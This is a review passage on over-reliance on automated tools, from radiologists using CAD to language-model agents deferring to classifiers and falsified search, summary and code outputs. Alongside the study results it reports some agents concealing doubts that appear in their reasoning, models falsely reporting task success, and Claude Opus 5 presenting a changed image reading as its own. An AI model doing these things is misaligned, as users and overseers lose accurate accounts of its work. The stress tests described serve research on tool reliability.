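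AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a small study suggesting that radiologists should first examine the images without the software's marks. Telling them to do so may not be enough, since the readers studied by Alberdi and colleagues were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks and still missed many unmarked cancers. Software could enforce the order by hiding the marks until the reader records a decision. A clinic could also forbid readers to withdraw a finding merely because the software had not marked it, though this would mean recalling more healthy women. Neither measure would help if readers searched less carefully on the first look because they expected the software to find whatever they missed.

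Explanations have had mixed results in reducing over-reliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze puzzles when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. If an AI draws its route through a maze, for example, anyone can see where the route crosses a wall. Mistakes in an explanation of a medical diagnosis are rarely so easy to see, and the explanation may mainly make the diagnosis sound more convincing.

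The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes research by Kunar and colleagues in which telling people an AI's accuracy made them rely on it too much and perform worse at finding cancers. An overall accuracy figure may help someone decide how often to follow the AI, but it doesn't show which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

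The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

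These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which in the Act's original text include medical devices.

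Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In the closest test of it here, Skitka's students who received training about errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training. If human reviewers did no better than the students with ordinary training, they would stop only about a third of a system's wrong instructions. Professionals with more time might catch many more, but the experiments with pilots and radiologists give no reason to assume that they would catch nearly all.

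Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs, who watched one screen together, missed as many events as people working alone. Two reviewers would give much better protection if each compared the photographs before seeing the system's score or the other's verdict.

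An organisation that depends on human review can measure how well that review works by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. A hospital could use old mammograms of cancers that its AI had missed and healthy ones that the AI had wrongly marked. The test cases would have to be rare, since reviewers who expect frequent errors will be more alert, so a reliable estimate could take months. Requiring radiologists to decide before they see the AI's marks would also take time, because they would have to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI. The extra time need not cancel the savings in a programme like MASAI, where AI reduced the work partly by sending low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two.

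## Language-model agents given a classifier as a tool

A language model, like the student pilot or the radiologist, can receive a classifier's output and decide what to do with it. The model only produces text, so a program has to connect it to the classifier. This program gives the model a task and a list of tools, with each tool's description and calling format. When the model writes a line in that format, the program runs the tool and adds the result, called the *tool return*, to the text. The model then continues from there, either calling another tool or giving a final answer, which the program may carry out as an action.

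The model reads a classifier's label as text, alongside its instructions and other evidence. The classifier can also return a confidence score, but no fixed rule determines how much weight the model gives to either.

Some designers build the whole agent around the classifier. *EviAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes radiology reports and plans its investigation around the diseases a classifier has detected in a chest X-ray. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which presents another chest X-ray agent, acknowledges that the agent may pass on incorrect evidence from its tools and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

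### Silent errors in *Tools Fail*

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, includes the example of a simulated household robot whose object detector labels a tomato as an apple. A second tool, which plans the robot's movements, relies on this label, and the plan goes wrong. The researchers call this a *silent error* because the detector returns an ordinary result with no error message.

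The first experiment used a simpler tool, a broken calculator. Five language models had to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and each prompt included a wrong answer from the calculator. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems with its best prompt and no calculator, but only 23% with the broken one. GPT-4 fell from 90% to 76%. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

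A detector's output is harder to check than arithmetic. The researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 214 outputs from a real object detector, along with the robot's camera image and task. The models had to reject outputs with mistakes that mattered to the task and accept the rest. Their best *F1 scores*, which combine the share of positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives found, were 69% and 67%.

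These scores may not show much skill. If half of the outputs deserved rejection, a program that rejected all of them would have an F1 score of 67% for rejections. The two models rejected too many outputs. Their accuracy was extremely low on outputs with no mistakes, and they often rejected outputs whose mistakes were harmless. A robot looking for a tomato doesn't need its detector to recognise the bread, and if it stops for every harmless mistake, it will never finish its task.

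These models are now two years old, but Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that agents still often accept false results from search and code tools.

### A neural network that labels research papers

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent adds any judgement to a classifier's output. The classifier is a *graph neural network*, a program that learns from items and the links between them. It sorts research papers into 40 subjects, using about 169,000 papers linked by citations. It represents each paper's text as a list of numbers, then combines that list with the lists of the papers linked to it. It repeats the combining step once, so papers two links away also affect the result, and then estimates a probability for each subject. Wang and Vemuri trained the classifier on papers with known subjects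 and kept it unchanged during the experiment.

The agent could make three calls to this tool. One returned the predicted subject with a confidence score. Another returned an anomaly score, which, according to the tool's description, was higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. The third returned the probability of a link between the paper and one of its neighbours (the papers linked to it).

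Wang and Vemuri compared four ways of labelling a paper, which they call arms:

- the agent with the graph neural network as a tool
- the agent with a lookup tool that listed up to ten neighbours and any known subjects
- the graph neural network alone
- the agent with no tool, using only the paper's title and abstract

They grouped the papers by *local homophily*, the share of a paper's neighbours that have the same subject as the paper. The agent never saw this figure, because calculating it requires the right answer. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over five runs with 50 papers per group:

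| Accuracy | Low homophily (under 30%) | Middle | High homophily (70% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network alone | 30% | 44% | 71% |
| Agent with the network | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| Agent with neighbour lookup | 13% | 40% | 81% |
| Agent with no tool | 16% | 20% | 42% |

The agent with the network gave the same answer as the network for 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on the group. This rate includes papers the network labeled correctly, but the network was wrong so often that the agent must have adopted at least 95% of its wrong labels in every group. The agent's answers with the network matched its answers without tools only 17% to 37% of the time.

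In 83% of queries, the agent made exactly one call. It read the label and never requested the anomaly score, although it could have made more calls. The paper gives no figure for how well the anomaly score identified the network's mistakes, so requesting it might not have helped.

High agreement alone does not prove over-reliance. The network was more accurate than the agent without tools in every group, so following it was sensible unless something about a paper indicated that the network was wrong. The result does show that the agent added nothing. Anyone using it would pay to run a language model and get the network's labels back, and would be mistaken to treat the agent's answer as a second opinion.

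### Agreement in smaller and different models

Wang and Vemuri repeated the test with smaller models from the same family. Average agreement with the network was 60% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% for the one with 3 billion and 98% for the one with 7 billion. A model with 0.5 billion parameters could hardly use the tool. Wang and Vemuri state in their subtitle that stronger models defer more, but nearly all of the increase came between the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models. Deferring more was an improvement there, because the 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the network, while the 3-billion model roughly matched it.

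Two other models about the size of Qwen2.5-7B also deferred less. Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%. They were right on only 32% and 36% of papers, compared with 49% for the network alone. An agent that overrides a classifier needs a way to tell when the classifier is wrong, which these models evidently lacked.

All of these models are small by 2026 standards. The trend may not continue, since the strongest Claude model in a small test by Roy and colleagues deferred to false tool findings far less than the weakest did.

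The researchers' prompt instructed the agent to call tools to gather evidence before answering, so the experiment shows what the agent did with the network's label, but not whether it would have consulted the network without that instruction. The original prompts were in Chinese, but Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network just as often when the researchers translated them into English.

### The oracle gap

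To estimate what deference costs, Wang and Vemuri imagine an *oracle* that knows the right answer. For each paper, it looks at the answers from the agent with the network, the agent with the neighbour lookup and the agent with no tool, and picks a right one if there is one. The *oracle gap* is the difference between its accuracy and that of the agent with the network:

oracle gap = P(at least one of the three answers is right) − P(the agent with the network is right)

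In the high-homophily group, the oracle is right on 93% of papers and the agent with the network on 71%, a gap of 22 percentage points. Using the neighbour lookup for every paper would recover 10 of those points, because its accuracy is 81%. Recovering the other 12 requires choosing the right method for each paper. The gap between the oracle and the agent is 12 points in the low-homophily group and 18 in the middle group.

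The high-homophily gap was only 12 points for the 3-billion model. The larger model was better at working out a paper's subject from its neighbours, but the accuracy of the agent with the network stayed at the network's level. The gap did not change significantly in the other two groups.

The gap is better understood as a limit on what a designer could gain by combining the three methods than as a measure of the agent's mistakes, which it overstates. Wang and Vemuri write that the agent had better alternatives available and did not use them, but the neighbour lookup belonged to a separate arm, so the agent with the network could not have called it.

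The oracle's accuracy is generous even as an upper limit, because it counts a paper as correct if any of the three methods is right. If methods with accuracies of 71%, 81% and 42% made their errors independently, at least one would be right on 97% of papers. Some of those right answers would be lucky guesses, which no rule could identify in advance.

### Gates that choose when to trust the classifier

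A practical system has to choose between methods without knowing the answer. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple *gate*, a rule outside the agent that decides which method to use for each paper. The gate measures how far the known subjects of the paper's neighbours agree with each other, which the researchers call purity. If purity is above 40%, the gate uses the neighbour lookup, and otherwise it uses the network.

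| Accuracy | Low homophily | Middle | High homophily | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the network | 29% | 44% | 71% | 48.1% |
| With the gate | 18% | 41% | 83% | 47.5% |
| Oracle | 41% | 62% | 93% | 65.6% |

The gate recovered about half of the gap in the high-homophily group but lost accuracy in the others. A likely reason is that a paper's neighbours can all share a label that differs from the paper's own. For example, a statistics paper might cite only work on machine learning.

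The overall figure gives the three groups equal weight. If half the papers in a collection were in the high-homophily group and a quarter in each of the others, the same gate would gain about 2.5 points. A gate's value therefore depends on the mix of cases, just as a detector's does. It is also easy to misjudge from a small test. The first of the five runs suggested an overall gain of seven points, which disappeared when the researchers added the other four.

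They then trained a gate on four features: purity, the network's confidence, the number of links, and disagreement among the neighbours. It reached 49.6%, no better than a purity rule with a carefully chosen threshold. To test whether a better gate was possible, they found, for each paper, the 31 papers from the other runs with the most similar features and used whichever method had worked best on those. This reached 53.7%, and a coarser version reached 50.8%. By these two estimates, a better gate could close between about a sixth and a third of the 17.5-point gap between the agent and the oracle.

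Wang and Vemuri conclude that these four features recover at most about a third of the possible gain, and that the main obstacle is missing information. This is plausible, but each comparison drew on only about 600 papers, so a method with more data might exceed their estimate using the same features.

The results were similar on a second network of Wikipedia articles about computer science. Agreement was between 96% and 100%, and the best gate recovered only 12% to 14% of the possible gain. However, the neighbour lookup now beat the graph neural network in the low-homophily group, by 38% to 25%, and lost to it in the high-homophily group. A rule for when to distrust the classifier, learned from the research papers, would therefore have been wrong for Wikipedia.

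### Stronger models and classifiers of images

Several 2026 studies give larger models real classifiers with natural errors, although they do not measure agreement in the same way. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that can see images, with six tools, including object detection and text recognition. They asked the model for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the rest, the call did not immediately change whether the answer was right.

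In a smaller sample, the tool returned a wrong result 309 times when the model already had the right answer, and the model gave up that answer 43 times (14%). It deferred to the tool far less than Qwen2.5-7B did to the graph neural network, perhaps because the larger model could check the image itself. The 14% figure is rough because another model judged which results were wrong, and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on 35% of the sample.

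Liu and colleagues also built a gate that allows or blocks each tool call. It reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and cut the amount of text processed by about a third. Accuracy stayed about the same, but rose by 1.65 points when the researchers trained the gate on similar questions. The gate acts before the tool runs, so it can block calls that are usually unhelpful but can't detect when a particular result is wrong.

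Agents can also rely too little on a classifier. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an expected part of an object and asked models whether the part was visible. A simulated detector correctly reported that it had not found the part. With this report, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only from 58% to 64%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 44% to 58%. This looks like under-reliance, but the report also included a low confidence score, which a model could reasonably have taken to mean that the detector was unsure.

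With several classifiers, false alarms can accumulate. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) combined seven detectors of manipulated images, each designed for particular kinds of manipulation. If each detector wrongly flagged 10% of authentic images, independently of the others, 52% of authentic images would trigger at least one false alarm. The researchers found severe false-positive rates when they simply merged the detectors' outputs.

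Their agent handles this in two stages. A language model first checks whether each detector suits the image and discards the output of any that don't, such as a face-manipulation detector when there is no face. A second model then examines the image and the remaining reports and chooses which to rely on. Both stages use a short description of what each detector can and cannot do. Filtering and better instructions helped consistently, but using a stronger model as the judge helped most, especially on unfamiliar kinds of images. Unlike the agent with the graph neural network, this judge could inspect the image and had explicit instructions to look for false alarms.

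Another approach is to train the agent on its tools' mistakes. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, gave an agent two models that answer questions about chest X-rays. During training, the agent tried trusting one or the other when they disagreed, and received a reward if its answer was right. When the tools disagreed and one was right, the trained agent chose the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative and 50% for choosing at random. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%. An untrained agent using both tools scored 69.3%, slightly below the 70.2% that the better tool scored alone.

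In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent to combine chest X-ray classifiers. They rewarded it for accurate probabilities, with a small bonus for overruling a wrong majority of the tools and an equal penalty for overruling a correct one. They report an average accuracy gain of 7.5% over individual tools and other baselines. This result is more encouraging than those for the graph neural network's gates, perhaps because the agent could learn from many labelled X-rays instead of four summary features. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to check that the gains carry over, and would have to check again whenever a supplier updated a classifier.

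## Agents that give up correct answers for false tool results

Language-model agents also use tools that return facts, findings and numbers instead of labels, such as search engines, other AI agents and programs that run code. Most experiments with deliberately falsified results use these tools. The experiments are relevant to classifiers because a label also reaches the model as text that may be wrong. The comparison has limits, because an agent may have better reason to trust a calculation than a label. A program that runs code almost never returns a wrong number, while a classifier has a measurable error rate and often returns a confidence score.

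### Falsified searches, summaries and calculations

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 14 language models with three tools. They altered only the part of each tool result that affected the answer.

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions, choosing their own queries and searching as often as they liked. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. In the main version this answer was plausible. An agent looking for the current German chancellor, for example, would read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former one.
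- **A sub-agent.** This is a second agent that summarises a document for the first. The agents had to summarise research papers and novels, 45 documents in all, and the sub-agent's report contained a false claim in place of one of the document's main claims.
- **A code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The executor ran their code correctly, but then multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. The factor changed the size of the number by up to a factor of two in the main version, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

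The *adoption rate* is how often an agent's final answer contained the false content, out of the cases in which that content reached the agent. The *override rate* is the same rate on items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The averages for plausible false content were:

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
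| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving false search results. Even when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time.

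Errors also spread from one step to the next. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of these tasks when the tools returned correct content, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned false content.

Yang and colleagues also tested four frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 of the search questions. The models' adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59%, and their override rates from 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%. Each model also had only one attempt without search, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

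### When following a false result is reasonable

The override rate is better evidence of over-reliance than the adoption rate, because the agent could have produced the right answer. But the agent doesn't know in advance that its answer is right. Suppose its own arithmetic is correct 85% of the time, an ordinary code executor returns a wrong number once in 1,000 runs, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the executor is right about 99.4% of the time. An agent that sided with the executor in these cases would nearly always be right in ordinary use but fail badly in this experiment.

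This defence doesn't cover every case. A positive number raised to any power is positive, so a negative result must be wrong however reliable the executor usually is. Agents did use this kind of evidence to some extent, adopting 14.7% of the false outputs with a reversed sign, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign. Adoption was also much lower for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to check by hand.

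Models benefit greatly from following web search results. Six of the models averaged about 53% accuracy without search and 94% with accurate search results. Even if every false result led to a wrong answer, search would still improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about 44% of searches returned false content. As with the breast-screening software, errors can do real harm even when the average benefit is large.

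In a reading test with four possible answers per question, false reports from a sub-agent overrode 91.9% of correct answers. This is one of the most striking results, but it is weak evidence of over-reliance because the agents could not read the document themselves. Without the report, their accuracy was only 40%, and random guessing would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of such questions. Many of the correct answers that the agents gave up were probably guesses, and the report was their only evidence about the document.

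### The same false content from a user

To see whether the tool itself made the difference, Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same false content in a message from the user:

| Adoption rate | From the tool | From the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% |

Whether the false result came from a tool or a user made little difference for search results and summaries but a very large difference for code output. The two code versions differed in more than the source, so the gap doesn't establish that models trust code executors and distrust people. In the tool version, the instructions told the agent to use the executor, and the agent had written the code itself, so it had good reason to expect the right number. In the user version, there was no executor, and the agent received only a number, which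 it could check by doing the arithmetic.

The contrast shows that these models could usually reject the false numbers. False code output overrode their correct answers 39.4% of the time when it came from the tool and 0.2% of the time when it came from the user's message. A developer who tests a model by pasting false results into the prompt could conclude that it almost never adopts them, and then see it adopt the same results from a tool.

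### Missing warnings

An agent that is unsure about a tool result can at least warn the user. Yang and colleagues found such a warning in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false search or code results. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave two-thirds of the warnings, and excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

The models' reasoning often contained more doubt than their answers did. When two Qwen models that write out their reasoning adopted false code output, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and the correct value in 73% and 64%. The answers almost never included this information. For two GPT models that provide only summaries of their reasoning, the summaries mentioned a conflict in at most 14% of such cases. The conflict figures may overstate how often a model identified the actual error, because remarks about rounding and formatting also counted as conflicts.

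A program that reads an agent's reasoning could catch some of these cases and hold the answer for review. It would work best with models whose full reasoning is available. Its users would have to accept some false alarms, because a model may also express doubt about a true result.

Instructions can improve reporting when a tool fails openly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks that they could not complete because a required tool had failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a stricter policy that set out the required evidence reduced it to 0.8%. A false result with no error message is harder to report because the agent must first recognise that something is wrong.

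### Prompts that ask the agent to check

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to compare the tool return with what it already knew. "Verify" told it to make one further, different check if the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to describe any conflict to the user and explain its choice. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy with honest returns and the second is the adoption rate for false ones:

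| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The "Verify" instruction had the best balance, since it reduced adoption of false results from all three tools and had almost no effect on accuracy when the tools returned correct results. However, it requires extra tool calls, which take time and money. Its effect also varied between models. It reduced GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output from 60% to 31%, but Qwen3-30B adopted more false summaries with the instruction than without it.

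The "compare" instruction also made agents doubt true results. With the sub-agent, on matched documents, it lowered adoption of false claims by 9.8 percentage points but also lowered accuracy with honest summaries by 4.5 points. Even if every false claim avoided became a correct summary, the instruction would be worthwhile only if more than about 31% of the sub-agent's reports were false. In web search, nearly all of the accuracy loss came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 91% to 72%. It probably searched less often with the instruction, since false content reached it in 49% of runs, down from 90% without it. The other five models lost almost nothing on average.

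The experiment was a hard test for "Verify" because a second check usually gave a false result too. Every new search returned the same false answer, and the sub-agent repeated the same report. Verification could probably help more with an independent source. The agent could also have exposed the code executor's fault by asking it to print the number 1, because it would have printed the false factor instead.

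Liu and colleagues also found that when a vision tool falsely reported that a visible object was absent, a sceptical prompt restored only some of the agent's confidence that the object was there.

### Reliability labels, training and steering

A tool's provider could attach a reliability rating to each result. Yang and colleagues did this with false search results and told the agents to consider the ratings. A "low" rating reduced average adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" rating left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. A numerical rating of 0.10 reduced it only to 71.5%. Ratings had no clear effect without the instruction to consider them.

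This is discouraging for designers who hope agents will make good use of a classifier's confidence score. But every search result in a test had the same rating, so the agent never had a better-rated one to choose. Ratings might help more when an agent has to choose between sources. The provider would also have to know which results are unreliable, and a wrong "high" rating could make matters worse.

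Training the models further did not help much either. The most consistent method was *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, here the one that resisted a false result. It reduced adoption of false results by 4.7 percentage points in one model and by less than two points in two others, with small losses of accuracy on true results. Training on examples of successful answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points and lowered its accuracy on true results by 11. Rewarding correct answers whether the tool result was true or false kept accuracy almost unchanged, but reduced adoption in only one of three models.

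These training runs were small; the preference method, for example, used 327 pairs. The chest X-ray agents that learned from their classifiers' mistakes did better, perhaps because those classifiers made natural errors, with patterns an agent could learn. The false search results blended into ordinary text and contained few such clues.

The last method was *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it writes. Yang and colleagues first showed that a simple statistical test of this state could distinguish almost perfectly between false and correct code outputs that the model had accepted. The state therefore contained information about the error, although the test may partly have detected numbers that looked implausible.

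Using this information proved difficult. On 100 problems with false outputs, mild steering of Qwen3-30B lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy from 23% to 29%. The strongest steering cut adoption to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of problems even when the executor returned correct outputs. In Gemma-4-31B, mild steering in the intended direction lowered accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%, while steering in the opposite direction raised it. Steering evidently does not simply raise or lower a model's distrust.

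Another approach is to compare the model's confidence in its own answer with the tool's expected reliability. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that tool evidence can correct weak answers but can also replace strong, correct ones, and proposes a method that protects an answer when the tool is likely to do more harm than good. This method follows the same logic as an action threshold and shares its weakness of needing a trustworthy estimate of confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, found that the calibration of agents' stated confidence depends on the type of tool they use.

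### A false finding about a medical image

Roy and colleagues ran a small pilot in August 2026 that more closely resembles the use of a classifier. They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, and answered again. The same finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model had called or in a message that attributed it to a radiologist.

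| Model | Correct answers from the image alone | Given up after the tool's finding | Given up after the radiologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5, the strongest tier, gave up nine answers when the claim was attributed to a radiologist but kept them when it was presented as the tool's finding. The reverse never happened. If the two versions were equally persuasive, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the difference is probably real, even with so few cases.

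The cause of this difference is unclear. The agent asked for the tool's finding and received it as structured data that named the tool. The radiologist's claim was an ordinary sentence in a user's message, which the agent had not asked for and could not avoid. The agent may have given more weight to a human expert, less weight to tool output in general, or more weight to anything in a user's message. Separating these explanations would require two more versions, one with a machine's claim in a user's message and one with a radiologist's claim that the agent retrieves through a tool. Gaube and colleagues changed only the label and found no such difference among clinicians.

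Some of the apparent resistance to the tool also came from not calling it. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. It gave up three correct answers in the eight cases where it did call the tool, a rate of 38%, compared with 20% across all 15.

Deferring to a radiologist may also have been sensible, since these models had no reason to think the claim was false and answered only 72% to 90% of the questions correctly on their own. Their justifications for changing answers are harder to defend. In one case, Opus 5 first described the curve of the patient's diaphragm as normal. After the radiologist's claim, it described the same curve as lost and presented this as its own reading of the image. An auditor who saw only the second answer could not tell that the agent had changed its mind.

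When instructed to verify automated findings against the image, the three weaker models gave up correct answers for false tool results less often. In Haiku 4.5, for example, the rate fell from 83% to 50%. The study used fewer cases than the 251 planned, so these percentages are rough. With so few cases, none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Why other tests find recovery or obedience

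*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a more optimistic result. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required several facts. They altered one important tool output, then let the agent continue and left later tool outputs unaltered. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of the runs they judged still ended with the right answer. In 54.8% of them, the agent reached that answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice well-written false evidence.

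This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because later tool calls could supply the truth in one experiment, while every call in the other supported the same falsehood. The ICML study also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly with its tools, which makes recovery from a false result more likely.

In one experiment in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents whose search tool kept returning misleading evidence did worse than agents that received no evidence. Agents that got a misleading result early on but accurate ones later did better than those with no evidence, though not as well as those that got accurate results throughout. But agents don't always recover after receiving accurate evidence. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, describes a case in which the agent fetched the correct data again after a silent error, then overwrote it while reasoning.

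Accuracy can also fall after a tool error because the right answer is no longer available. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that altering tool outputs reduced accuracy more than any other disturbance for every model tested. One type of alteration removed evidence, and a human judge could at least partly recover the answer from only 35% of the outputs it altered most heavily.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for the opposite fault, in which an agent calls a tool and then ignores the result. In 750 of its tasks, the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorised, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The model passes if it reports the tool's value. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result in only 0.7% to 5.5% of these tasks.

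This low rate does not show that agents judge tools well, because the finance prompt describes the tool return as "ground truth" and instructs the model to report it even if it seems wrong. An unexpected share price is as likely to be news as an error, and a model cannot tell which from the number alone. A model that followed every tool would never fail in this way on Soni's test but would have an override rate of 100% on Yang and colleagues' test, because the first test rewards the same willingness to follow a tool that the second penalises.

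Agents can also rely too little on their inputs. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, by Wang, Leong and colleagues, describes agents in simulated physical environments that keep their earlier assumptions despite clear contrary observations. Making such an agent more sceptical of its inputs could make it perform worse.

### Do stronger models defer less?

In Yang and colleagues' main test, larger models usually adopted less false content than smaller models from the same family, with lower adoption rates in 13 of 15 comparisons. Letting Qwen models reason before answering reduced adoption in web search by about 18 percentage points. The frontier models still adopted about half of the false search results. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was not in that group, had a somewhat lower adoption rate of 41% on the full set of questions.

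Skill at the task explains little of the difference between model families. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60% of the false code outputs and Muse Glimmer adopted 5%. In the medical pilot, Haiku 4.5 read the images best on its own but also deferred most to the false tool. Differences in training are a plausible cause, although neither experiment tested this directly.

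On Soni's test, larger models followed the tool more. Llama 3.1 ignored 30% of the tool's results at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 5% at 7 billion to 2% at 72 billion. This is compatible with the other findings if larger models are better at following instructions, since the models in this test were told to obey the tool. It also fits the graph neural network experiment, where the smallest models gained accuracy by deferring more.

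Less deference is an improvement only if the agent still uses true results. In Roy and colleagues' pilot, Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. An accurate tool could have corrected all five of the questions the model had answered wrongly on its own, but at most two of its 18 answers depended on what the tool reported. The model would look excellent in a test with only false tool results and poor in one with only true results. To measure whether an agent can judge a classifier, a developer has to give it both true and false outputs, in roughly the proportions it will meet in use.

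## Code auditors that check false alarms but accept false assurances

Static analysis tools search a program's source code for flaws without running it. They raise many false alarms, so software companies have started to ask language models which alarms are real. The models can check each claim against the code, unlike the agents that received false search results. Liu and Gao (2026) used this setting in *Trusting the Tool* to compare how models respond to two kinds of untrue claim about the same code. A *false alarm* is an untrue claim that something is wrong, and a *false assurance* is an untrue claim that something is safe. Most of the models checked false alarms but often accepted false assurances, and some missed real vulnerabilities as a result.

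### Why companies ask language models to judge alarms

A static analyser works out how data could move through a program and raises an alarm if a dangerous path looks possible. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that analysers consider more paths than the program can take, because leaving some out could mean missing a bug.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a web program that stores a visitor's input in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless text under another. The program then retrieves the harmless text and uses it in a system command. Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn that a visitor could inject a command. They detect that the visitor's data enters the table and that some data leaves it, but they don't track which key the program uses.

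Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and 328 of them (76%) were false. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so the false ones would take 55 to 109 hours. A method combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

Xiong and Zhang tested agents on a collection of small programs in which at least one of four analysers had wrongly flagged over 92% of the harmless cases. The best agent reduced this rate to 6.3%, but aggressive filtering sometimes dismissed real vulnerabilities. The analysers often raised the same false alarms, so they were not independent checks on each other.

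These systems use a model to judge an analyser's alarms. The analyser can also give the model guarantees, for example that the program always checks a number before using it. If a guarantee is wrong, the model may miss a flaw it would otherwise have found.

### Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions

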